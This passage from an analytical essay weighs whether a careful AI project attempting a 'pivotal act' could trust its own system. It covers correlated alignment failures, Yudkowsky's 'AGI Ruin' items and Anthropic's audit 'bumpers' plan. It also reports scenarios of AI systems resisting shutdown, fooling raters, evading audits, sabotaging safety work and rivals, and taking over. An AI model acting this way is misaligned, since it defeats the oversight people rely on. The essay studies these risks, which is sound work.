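The example also assumes that people are safe only if all ten systems are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein question this assumption in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. They tentatively think humanity would be safer with a large population of these systems than with a single one, because a critical mass of aligned systems might protect people even if most of the others were misaligned. They acknowledge that a long war between the systems could kill human bystanders. If people are safe whenever at least six of the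 ten systems in the example are aligned, the default risk falls from 89% to about 3%.

The default risk also falls if the first system finished defeats the rest. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first system wins whenever it can attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. In their example, the lag is months, attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. If the winner alone decides what happens to humanity, nine more builders add no risk, and the default risk is the 20% chance that the winner is misaligned.

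So the ten-builder case needs conditions between these two. One misaligned system must be able to ruin everything despite the aligned systems around it, and companies that build aligned systems first must not use them to stop later builders. Like Yudkowsky's sponge, their systems would be safe but would do nothing about careless rivals. Planners who rely on the example have to expect other successful builders to leave their rivals alone, while planning to stop their own.

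### Whether projects would fail together

The example depends largely on the ten outcomes being independent. If they are fully correlated, so that either all the systems are aligned or none is, default risk falls from 89% to 20%. The project's own system still has an 80% chance of being aligned, but the rescue rate is zero because it would never succeed when the others fail. Anyone who believed this would have no reason for deep pessimism.

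Builders' outcomes can be correlated even if the builders never communicate, because they are all attempting the same task. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 20% chance that it is hard. Each builder succeeds 97% of the time if it is easy and 12% of the time if it is hard, and for a given difficulty the builders succeed or fail independently. Each builder's overall chance of success is still 80%, but all ten now succeed 59% of the time, so default risk is 41%.

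A pessimist who already puts the default risk at 95% can work backward from that figure. If builders still succeed 97% of the time when alignment is easy and 12% of the time when it is hard, a 95% default risk implies only about a 7% chance that alignment is easy. Any one system then has about an 18% chance of being aligned, compared with 74% if the builders were independent.

| How the ten outcomes are related | Default risk if each system has an 80% chance | Each system's chance if default risk is 95% |
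|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89% | 74% |
| Linked by a shared difficulty, as in the example | 41% | 18% |
| Fully correlated | 20% | 5% |

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method is most useful if the versions fail on different inputs, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

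Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how programmers' tendency to introduce certain faults makes separately written versions of a program fail together. Littlewood states more generally, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, that whenever the chance of failure varies with the conditions, systems with several components are less reliable than they would be if the components failed independently. In alignment, the unknown difficulty of the problem is one such condition, and it is the same for every builder.

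Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where any one that works is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the risk is still 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Correlation therefore makes layers of protection less useful. It has the opposite effect in a world where ten builders must all succeed, which becomes less dangerous when their failures are correlated.

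Dung and Mai also compare seven real alignment techniques to see whether the same conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, would cause several of them to fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable variation. If companies choose from the same set of techniques, they will often be exposed to the same failures, even if they combine the techniques differently.

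Large language models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that builders' systems may become more alike as they improve.

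*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

These studies measured wrong answers, and misalignment is a different kind of failure. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because they learned from much the same text, but that doesn't imply that they would both turn against their builders. Nobody has comparable data on superhuman systems. Still, the studies make it harder to assume that systems are independent just because different companies built them.

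Commercial incentives are another reason to expect correlation. Training a leading model is very expensive and running extra copies is comparatively cheap, so many organisations will use the leader's system instead of training their own. Those that train their own have reason to copy a method that has already worked, because a failed run costs so much. And if companies use their current AI systems to help build the next ones, flaws in a widely used system could spread to many successors.

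Other considerations suggest that alignment outcomes at different companies are more independent. Companies vary the final training of their models to suit different products, which could affect alignment even if the basic method is the same. They may also try very different approaches while no approach is known to work. If the main danger is carelessness, the outcomes could be fairly independent, since one company's carelessness need not affect another's system.

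Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer some evidence that models that differ more are less likely to fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how alike two models were by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. They then checked how often the same models gave matching wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the least similar. Even very different models therefore failed together more often than chance would predict.

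A project could try to avoid the failures of its rivals by using unusual methods. That would make its outcome more independent of theirs, but wouldn't by itself make success likely. If the outcome is fully independent, the project's rescue rate equals its own chance of success. An unusual method with a 10% chance of working would then give a rescue rate of 0.10, so the planner would still need a reason to think this particular method is likely to work.

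## Whether the pessimism is about technology or about people

One pessimist thinks nobody will know how to align a superhuman system in time, while another thinks the methods will exist but careless companies won't use them. Both might give default development a 5% chance of going well, but only the second has much reason to trust a careful project.

Splitting the chance of success into two parts makes the difference easier to see. F is the probability that the best builder could align a superhuman system before its deadline, counting anything it could still discover. U is the probability that builders in general do what alignment requires, given that it is possible. Default development then goes well with probability F × U. A careful project can raise U, perhaps to 100%, but its chance of success can't exceed F.

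| What the pessimist believes | F | U | Default development goes well | A perfectly careful project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will know how | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Some of each | 50% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Builders will be careless | 90% | 5.6% | 5% | 90% |

A pessimist who gives default development a 5% chance and their own project an 80% chance must put F at 80% or higher, and so U at one in sixteen or lower. They must think that alignment is probably achievable but that builders will almost always fail to achieve it. These beliefs fit together more easily if one careless company can ruin everyone, as in the example of ten builders.

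*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) similarly distinguishes the "problem profile", the technical facts that nature fixes, from the "competence profile", the range of problems that a civilisation would manage to survive. Competence has three main parts: making progress on safety, judging how dangerous a system is, and holding back when it is too dangerous. A careful project in a hurry may judge danger better than its rivals, but it isn't automatically better at making progress on safety, and its deadline limits how long it can hold back.

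### Yudkowsky's "technical difficulties"

In an online chat in September 2021, an invited participant asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical difficulties or from social ones, such as failures of coordination. He replied, "Technical difficulties." He expected everybody to die even if the social situation were vastly better, because he thought a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. He thought a handful of major governments could do so only if they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

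The participant objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a civilisation that shut down computing progress and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. Given any level of coordination he found remotely plausible, he saw the problem as technical.

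Another participant restated Yudkowsky's view as the claim that the nearest competitor is less than two years behind and that aligning an AGI takes longer than that, even for a team that already knows how to build an unaligned one. If alignment takes thirty years, a worldwide halt of that length would prevent the disaster, so the objector can call it a failure of coordination. A discovery that cut the work to one year would also prevent it, so Yudkowsky can call it a technical failure. They disagree about which of these changes is realistic enough to consider.

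A careful project is no better off whether the problem is described as technology or as people. It has two years for a job that takes thirty, and being careful doesn't give it more time. The people responsible for the deadline are outside the project. Pessimism about alignment therefore leaves room for confidence in one's own system only if it is narrower than "the problem is people" and concerns mistakes that a single project could avoid by itself in the time its rivals leave it.

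Yudkowsky's other answers fit the technical reading. He thought that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he said he was gloomy about what happens once the technology spreads further. He also thought that a builder that kept its work from spreading and had two years to work with would still need a miracle. That scenario removes the leaks and the immediate race, which are much of the human part of the problem, but his estimate hardly improves, so his F in the table is very low.

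### Alignment with a textbook from the future

In item −1 of "AGI Ruin", written nine months later, Yudkowsky explains why he considers alignment possible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky's analogy comes from the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Each unit in such a network applies a small formula to its input. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped formula called the sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, is very simple. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier researchers could have used it, but they hadn't thought of it or hadn't seen how useful it was. Yudkowsky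 expects the first builders of a dangerous AI to be working with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

So he sees missing knowledge as the main obstacle. Six months would be enough for a project that had the book, and many hurried projects would have that long. Haste is harmful because it leaves no time to discover the knowledge the book contains. He thinks people would also succeed with unlimited retries, which would give them that time.

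A project racing to build first has neither the textbook nor the retries. Caution might help its members recognize that the textbook is missing, which is valuable because they can then decide not to switch their system on. But their plan calls for switching it on, and if they do, they will be applying the same incomplete knowledge as everyone else, though more conscientiously.

There are two ways to resist this conclusion. The project might have already found part of the textbook, in which case it should be able to point to the discovery. Or a partial version might be enough. Yudkowsky thinks that a team able to build a powerful AGI that was less than roughly certain to kill everybody could probably get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. On his view, most of the difficulty is in getting the risk below near-certainty. Someone who accepts this and gives their own project even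 odds is therefore mostly claiming even odds that the project has already overcome that difficulty.

### Carlsmith's premise and Soares's reply

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability. One premise, about the difficulty of alignment, is that building capable, planning AI systems that would not seek power in harmful ways once deployed will be much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this premise 40%, and multiplying the probabilities of all six gave a risk of about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These estimates were made before today's systems existed.

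This premise is about both technology and people. A reader can accept it because they think alignment is very hard, or because they think builders will deploy almost anything that looks good on the surface.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 95% for the same premise, and much of his reasoning was about people. He expected the period just before catastrophe to be chaotic and described some scenes from it. In one, a system draws up plans to kill everybody, and its builders retrain it until the plans no longer show. In another, the employees who see that the system is misaligned have too little influence to stop the work. In a third, a government is already running a stolen copy in a risky way, and the team deploys its own system because that seems less dangerous than waiting.

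A careful project would do better in the first two scenes, because the worried employees would be in charge and would know that hiding a symptom isn't a cure. But in the third scene, the team has weighed the risks and decided to go ahead with a system it knows is unsafe. The plan to build first is meant for that situation, and good intentions make a team more likely to end up in it.

Soares is less pessimistic about the technical problem than his overall risk of 77% might suggest. He expected alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between the first team having a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one, but he didn't expect it to be a feat of "herculean difficulty". He would have given much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, and he said that most of his remaining hope came from having more time than he expected.

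Carlsmith disagreed about how much time researchers would have. He expected them to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to teach them something about the real problem, with increasing help from AI tools. He worried that picturing one big red button, pressed with almost no data, would mislead people. If he is right, a careful project could benefit from its caution because it would have failures to learn from. But other companies would have about the same amount of time and data, so the default risk would be lower too.

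Soares also sketched an argument in which survival needs three things: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. For illustration, he supposed someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%, though he said these were not his own figures. A careful project can supply the competent culture, which raises the last figure to 100% and the total to 37.5%. But a project that must act within two years of its nearest rival may not have had twenty years to prepare, and if all three conditions are necessary, the chance of survival is then zero. Carlsmith replied, reasonably, that people would have some chance of surviving without all three.

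Other reviews of Carlsmith's report show how much estimates of risk can depend on the expected human response. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put the premise about alignment difficulty at 75%, and an anonymous reviewer put it at 80%. Yet Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, and the anonymous reviewer put it at 2%. Most of the gap came from the next premise, that misaligned systems would cause enormous damage. Kokotajlo gave it 90%, while the anonymous reviewer gave it 10% because they expected early warnings to lead people to correct the problem. That optimism doesn't carry over to a pivotal act, which has to work on the first critical try.

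None of these people measured anything. Soares got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from quick figures for the six-step version. He took the gap as a sign that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the answer. The eight-point difference between one person's two estimates gives a fair idea of how precise such numbers are.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. First, how likely is it that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research? Second, how likely is that outcome because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended? Forty-four people replied. Their median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

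In the first question, "enough" research meant something like ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated minds, working for two hundred subjective years before AGI arrives. That is two million person-years, more than half the figure the previous section used for Apollo. A high answer therefore means that an enormous effort would have made the difference, which is no reason to expect a small team with a deadline to succeed.

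Human risk can't be calculated by subtracting the first answer from the second, because several people gave a higher figure for the first question. One of them did so because they were also counting dangers other than misalignment that have technical solutions. Another respondent said they would be much more optimistic if the ten thousand researchers built the AI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint that the builders might ignore.

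The individual comments are more useful than the averages. One person gave 20% and 90%, explaining that the world needed a major effort on many things besides technical research. Another gave 26% and 66%, and listed reasons for the gap: the builder might apply a known solution badly or not at all, aligned systems might always be somewhat less capable and lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. A careful project clearly helps with bad application. It helps with competition only if it can accept a weaker system and still finish ahead of everyone else, and it doesn't help if alignment is impossible.

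At the other extreme, one forecaster gave 98% and 96%. This person expected builders to be careless, but also thought that too little technical research would almost certainly ruin the future. Such a forecaster can believe companies are reckless and still have no confidence in a careful company.

Only about 38% of the people Bensinger approached took part, and he warned that their views might have affected whether they replied. His survey's phrase "drastically less" valuable could also include a pleasant future that falls far short of a better one, so the answers are not estimates of the chance of extinction. Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, surveyed a similar group of 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Their respondents gave a median of only 10% and a mean of 23% for existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, which should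 if anything be more likely than what Bensinger asked about.

### How far the risk depends on effort

More recent estimates, in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), tie the chance that AI systems take over to the level of political will. Under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation, about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities, Greenblatt estimates the risk at 7%. Under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, the estimate is 75%.

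Under Plan B, the United States government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. Under Plan D, the company building the AI has little interest in the problem, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan C is closest to the careful project in this dispute. Under it, a company with a lead of two to nine months uses that time to work on misalignment and aims to hand over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is rough. Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, so he evidently believes that effort at a single company can matter.

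Greenblatt's range is a real example of estimates that differ widely with effort but are still consistent. If every case that ends well under Plan E would also end well under Plan A, then about 91% of the cases that end badly under Plan E would end well under Plan A.

But Plan A reduces the risk partly by controlling everybody. International cooperation gives the builders time and keeps reckless groups from building a dangerous system first. A company acting alone can't credit either benefit to its own carefulness. It has two to nine months, compared with ten years under Plan A.

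These are also one person's judgements. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, and according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* he ranked second for accuracy among 413 entrants who forecast AI developments in 2025. That is a good reason to take his opinion seriously, but those forecasts could be checked within a year, and nobody has yet seen how a superhuman system turns out under any of the plans. Effort also doesn't explain the whole difference between 75% and 7%. Governments that cooperate for ten years have probably seen something that frightened them, so the world of Plan A may differ in other ways, including how visible misalignment is.

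A deep pessimist also cannot simply adopt Greenblatt's 7% estimate of takeover risk under Plan A, because Greenblatt gives even Plan E a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, five times the 5% that the pessimist gives default development. One way to adapt his estimates is to keep the improvement in odds. Going from Plan E to Plan A changes the odds of takeover from 3 to 1 in favour to about 13 to 1 against, an improvement by a factor of about 40. A pessimist who starts at 19 to 1 in favour of disaster and applies the same factor still ends with a 32% risk under Plan A, with its ten years of work and strong international cooperation.

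From that starting point, the careful project's odds of success must improve by a factor of 19 to become even, and by a factor of 76 to reach an 80% chance. A pessimist who gives a company with a few months' lead an 80% chance must believe that the lead improves the odds almost twice as much as Greenblatt thinks all of Plan A would.

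## Whether a system built for one limited task is easier to trust

An improvement that large could come from the system itself. A careful project wants an AI that would do one job and stop, whereas pessimists fear one that would pursue its own goals across the whole world. Nobody would have to settle what a good future looks like before using the limited system. If such a system is much easier to align, the transfer premise is partly false, and the project could succeed where default builders fail even if its staff were no better.

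### MIRI's 2017 strategy

MIRI explained why it wanted such a system in a 2017 strategy summary, which Rob Bensinger later quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI started with the outcome it wanted and worked backwards, considering at each step what would most likely have come before.

The outcome is a good long-run future, which MIRI thought nobody could yet describe with much confidence. It thought anyone who rushed to lock in one version would probably make catastrophic mistakes. People would therefore first need a stable period long enough to develop better judgment and solve the harder alignment problems. They can't have one while anybody with an AGI might destroy the world, so someone has to end what MIRI called the acute risk period. That would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get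 it soon enough was to have AGI systems carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.

MIRI wanted developers to build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period, because it expected alignment to be very hard and extra capabilities to make it harder. Bensinger warns that "minimal" applies only to the capabilities, and that developers should still over-engineer the alignment.

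The summary then names two things that would explain a success. One is that what MIRI called an operationally adequate project has a large enough technological lead to spend a lot of time on safety. The other is that the developers understand the system from the inside. They can say which problem each part works on and how the parts interact, and they make only changes that preserve this understanding. MIRI thought researchers would have to choose designs with this in mind from early on, because it didn't think most kinds of AGI could be aligned afterwards without delays of several years.

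A hurried project that uses modern training methods can still build a system for a limited task, but without understanding how it works. If MIRI was right about the delays, a lead of a year or two is too short to make up for that. The 2017 strategy therefore supports building a limited system but gives little reason to trust one that hasn't been verified.

In an invented example, a pessimist gives default development a 5% chance of success because it has to meet two requirements. Builders must choose a goal that is safe to give a very powerful system (a 20% chance), and training must then instill that goal (25%). If a limited task removes the first requirement completely, the chance of success for the pessimist's own system rises to 25%. It reaches 80% only if the pessimist gives training an 80% chance of instilling the chosen goal, which means that nearly all their pessimism was about choosing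 the goal.

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky calls it lethally difficult to get an AI to carry out a pivotal task without killing everyone, which is a lower bar than giving it exact human values. His pessimism is already about a limited system, so readers who get theirs from "AGI Ruin" can't answer it by limiting the system.

### Why the system cannot be safe through weakness

The obvious way to make a system safer is to make it less capable. In item 5 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky uses a sponge as the extreme case and calls the problem with it the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

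In item 7 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky says nobody has found a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. Such an act would have to stop every other builder and be impossible for people to do without AI. The AI performing it would also have to be passively safe, meaning too weak to do much harm even if it were misaligned. The other builders don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the project trying to stop them, so that project needs a system that can work out things its own staff were nowhere near working out. He thinks a system like that is no longer safe through weakness.

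Yudkowsky argues in item 8 that builders also can't train in only the useful skill, because the methods that are easiest for training to find also work on problems nobody wanted solved. For example, a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He concludes in item 9 that the builders of a pivotal system would be running something able to kill everybody, and only good design would keep it from doing so. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

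These items rule out relying on a system's weakness for safety, but dangerous systems can still be run safely. Most nuclear reactors, for example, never melt down. A limited system might be easier to design safely than an unlimited one, even if both are dangerous. Item 8 also fits some systems less well than others. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well and can't do much else. But no one has described a pivotal act that such a specialised program could perform.

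Item 7 is also less secure than it sounds. Yudkowsky supports it mainly by arguing that people have looked for a pivotal weak act without finding one, and that there is no particular reason for one to exist. One remaining possibility is to use a very large number of AIs, each about as able as a good engineer. Together they might do in a month what people couldn't do in ten years, although none of them would be far more capable than its overseers.

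### Side effects and human values

A limited task may also be harder to specify than it sounds. Bensinger's example is a deliberately trivial goal: putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. He calls being able to get an AGI to do this safely "strawberry alignment", and he thinks it is about as hard as getting one to stop other builders. The ambitious alternative is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's attempt to define what humanity really wants, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

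Bensinger considers strawberry alignment vastly easier. He thinks that if people knew how to do it, humanity would have "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing, which could mean as little as 10%. People would still have to build the system, choose the right task and carry it out in time.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suspects that aligning an AI to a limited task could be harder than aligning it to everything a given agent wants. She argues that what a given agent wants is a natural concept and probably has a fairly short mathematical description. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" has no such description, because what counts as "undesirable" is very complex. An AI that knows which side effects people would mind knows much of what people value.

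Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a known utility function, there would be no need for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Without one, builders would have to extract human preferences from data gathered while the system was still at a safe level of intelligence. The system would then have to apply those preferences at a dangerous level of intelligence, to options nobody had considered. Builders could not tell by observation whether it had the preferences right, because a powerful system can fool or kill the people who rate its answers. He judged this "much, much, much more difficult" than training the system to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown from its operators.

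Kosoy thought the problem was tricky but probably solvable. In her approach, the AI would work out what people had been like before it was switched on, so nothing it did to them afterwards could change the answer. She acknowledged that the concepts this relies on are hard to define. She also expected researchers to make much of the progress before anyone could build AGI, which a project already in a race can't count on.

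John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, sided with Kosoy. He doubted that anyone could define "limited impact" without a lot of information about which changes to the world people care about. Bensinger suggested limiting what the AI thinks about instead of its effects. It might think only about, say, five cubic feet of space and build a machine there. Wentworth objected that the AI would still affect the parts of the world it ignored. He expected an AI building tiny machines in a one-metre cube to give off enormous amounts of waste heat.

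Bensinger accepted this for an AI as intelligent as physics allows, but he had in mind one that was only slightly superhuman and did vast amounts of ordinary engineering, with rare bursts of genius. Its builders could put the cube in Antarctica and watch for toxic waste. The waste would be much less dangerous than a plot, because an AI that never thinks about the outside world can't design its waste to escape notice or plan how to avoid being switched off. His hunch was that the ability to restrict an AI's thoughts this way would get people more than 80% of the way to saving the world, although he hoped nobody would have to rely on it.

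The proposal is a good example of what a planner needs, because it includes a specific difference between the project's system and everyone else's and a reason the difference would help. But Bensinger also said he didn't know what research would make it possible. Until somebody finds out, a project can't count it towards its rescue rate.

Bensinger's best argument for the limited task is that developers may not have time for anything more ambitious. If rivals are a few months or years behind, he thinks coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is out of the question, while a limited system is a gamble that could realistically succeed. He concedes to Kosoy that the limited task isn't necessarily easier in every respect. His argument makes the limited system the better gamble, but its odds could still be very poor.

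### Systems that accept correction

Corrigibility would help a project because its operators wouldn't have to get everything else right. If the system lets them correct it, they can fix a slightly wrong goal when they notice it. But Yudkowsky's comparison with CEV doesn't imply that corrigibility is likely to be achieved. If the chance of achieving CEV in time were one in a thousand, corrigibility could be fifty times as likely and still have only a 5% chance.

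"AGI Ruin" says in item 23 that corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown, conflicts with reasoning about how to reach a goal. An AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off, and the same applies to almost any goal. MIRI tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. Item 23 adds that some of the reasoning behind this resistance may appear only at high levels of intelligence, so good behaviour in weaker systems might not last.

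*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong essay, is more optimistic. It argues that an AGI that follows instructions is easier to build than one that shares human values, and that the people in charge of AI projects will prefer it anyway because they like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, the operators of such a system can find and correct errors in its alignment as it grows more capable. This partly answers item 23, because a system whose main goal is to follow its operators' instructions has less reason to resist an instruction to stop. But training might not produce that goal.

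The same essay is doubtful about the pivotal act. It argues that if AI improves slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build tiny machines that melt every GPU. It would have to hack and sabotage other projects, then monitor the world to prevent new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. Slow progress would make the system easier to trust because it leaves time for correction that fast progress would not, but it would also make the task harder. A commenter pointed out that if the first AGI to attack would win, a pivotal act must be feasible. The author replied that a feasible act can still be very difficult, and later concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt one even if it were risky.

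Correction also helps least while the system is shutting down every rival in the world, which is when the project needs it most. Operators can correct the system while it is planning, but a serious mistake at this later stage may leave nobody able to correct it.

### Many institutions instead of one system

A pessimist can accept that no pivotal act is weak and conclude that nobody should attempt one alone, as Critch (2022) does in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes item 7 and agrees with it. But because he thinks it is dangerous for a single actor to change the world, he argues for spreading the change across many states and companies, which he calls a pivotal process.

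Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each designed, built or installed part of it, changing the world piece by piece. Critch claims that trying to coordinate in this way is safer and more practical than the alternative, though he doesn't predict that people will manage it.

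He also argues that the plan would reduce its own chance of success and bring forward the deadline that was supposed to justify it. If other laboratories knew that one laboratory was planning to burn everyone's GPUs, they would hurry to get there first. That laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive.

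Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about the fact that such things are scary. Another commenter thought software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be so complex that a superhuman AI could hack it.

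Critch's process doesn't depend on an unverified superhuman system if people can build the immune system with ordinary engineering. But if they need superhuman AI to design it, spreading the work across ten institutions may only mean having to align ten unverified systems. His proposal is most attractive if item 7 is wrong and something less than superhuman is enough.

### Using AI to align stronger AI

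The most popular limited task today is alignment research itself. A project builds AI systems near human level, has them work out how to align stronger ones, and hands over more of the work as they improve. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour this way. He describes one feedback loop in which AI makes AI more capable and another in which AI makes it safer, and says the second has to keep up with the first.

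The plan depends on what *AI for AI safety* calls a "sweet spot", a range in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. This is close to the pivotal weak act that item 7 says doesn't exist, except that the AI produces knowledge, and nobody has to use it to stop every rival straight away. Carlsmith is unsure that people will benefit from such a range, and especially unsure that it would last. His main worries are that people won't be able to evaluate the research, that the AIs might sabotage safety work in particular, and that the AIs might have dangerous opportunities to go rogue.

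People have to trust something different at each stage. At first they must trust that the helper isn't working against them, or that they would catch it if it were. Then they must trust its research, including the parts they can't check, and its judgment that the next system is safe. Eventually they must trust its decisions about what to do with rivals, because events will be moving too fast for people to decide.

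Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for the first stage. It compares developers to a child bowling for the first time, who will hit some pins if there are bumpers along the gutters. Developers train a model as well as they can, then audit it with many different methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They repeat this until the signs disappear or they have to admit that the approach isn't working. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if a new warning sign appears, they look for the cause again.

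The plan assumes that this loop will end after fairly few attempts and that the resulting model will very probably be aligned. Anthropic wasn't certain of either. As evidence that auditors can detect misalignment, it said in 2025 that there were essentially no naturally occurring cases that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. But each round of the loop selects somewhat for models that can evade the tests. After enough failures, the model that finally passes may be the one best at evading them.

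How worrying that is depends on the developer's initial pessimism. A developer might think that each attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, and that the audits catch 98% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. That developer can be 98% confident that a model that passes is aligned. A pessimist who trusts the audits just as much but gives each attempt a 5% chance can be only about 72% confident.

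The bumpers are also meant only for AI at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects both assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. Such systems might evade the audits in ways no human tester could anticipate. Anthropic hopes that by then aligned human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. So even if the plan works perfectly, it produces a trustworthy helper, and the superhuman system still has to be aligned.

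### Handing over the work

The alignment roadmap published with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) covers what happens next. *AI 2040* is a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap is for a less fortunate world, Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months.

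Under the roadmap, the company keeps increasing its AI's capabilities until the AI could take over AI development and safety research if it were aligned. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make sure the AI is aligned and good at safety work. Pausing earlier would be safer in the short run, but weaker AIs would contribute less to the research. After the pause, the company hands the AIs responsibility for building their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions.

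The AIs then have to deal with rivals who are still catching up. The AIs might find a way to align AI that takes few resources and give it to everyone, persuade governments to regulate, or stay ahead. They might also sabotage the competition, which would again be a pivotal act, but with the AIs in charge of it.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the hope that the first AIs people defer to wouldn't need to be perfect. If they were aligned, wise and competent enough, they would make their successors better in all three respects while remaining answerable to some group of humans, so small flaws would shrink from one generation to the next.

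If flaws don't shrink from one generation to the next, each added generation makes failure more likely. If each of ten handovers independently has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% would require each handover to succeed almost 98% of the time. Whether errors shrink or accumulate therefore matters more than how well the first system does on its tests, and nobody has observed such a sequence of handovers.

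The roadmap calls itself a very rough draft and says that the most likely outcome of following it is arguably that misaligned AI takes over. An *AI 2040* author also agreed with a critic that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the job may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Even the people who have worked out the limited-task plan in detail don't claim even odds of success for a company with a few months' lead.

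The roadmap also considers using AI to scan and simulate human brains, as in the pivotal act with fifty fast-running simulated researchers. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous spending. It calls the idea almost hopeless under Plan C, because the company's lead would run out years before the first simulated researcher started work.

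### How errors could pass from helper to successor

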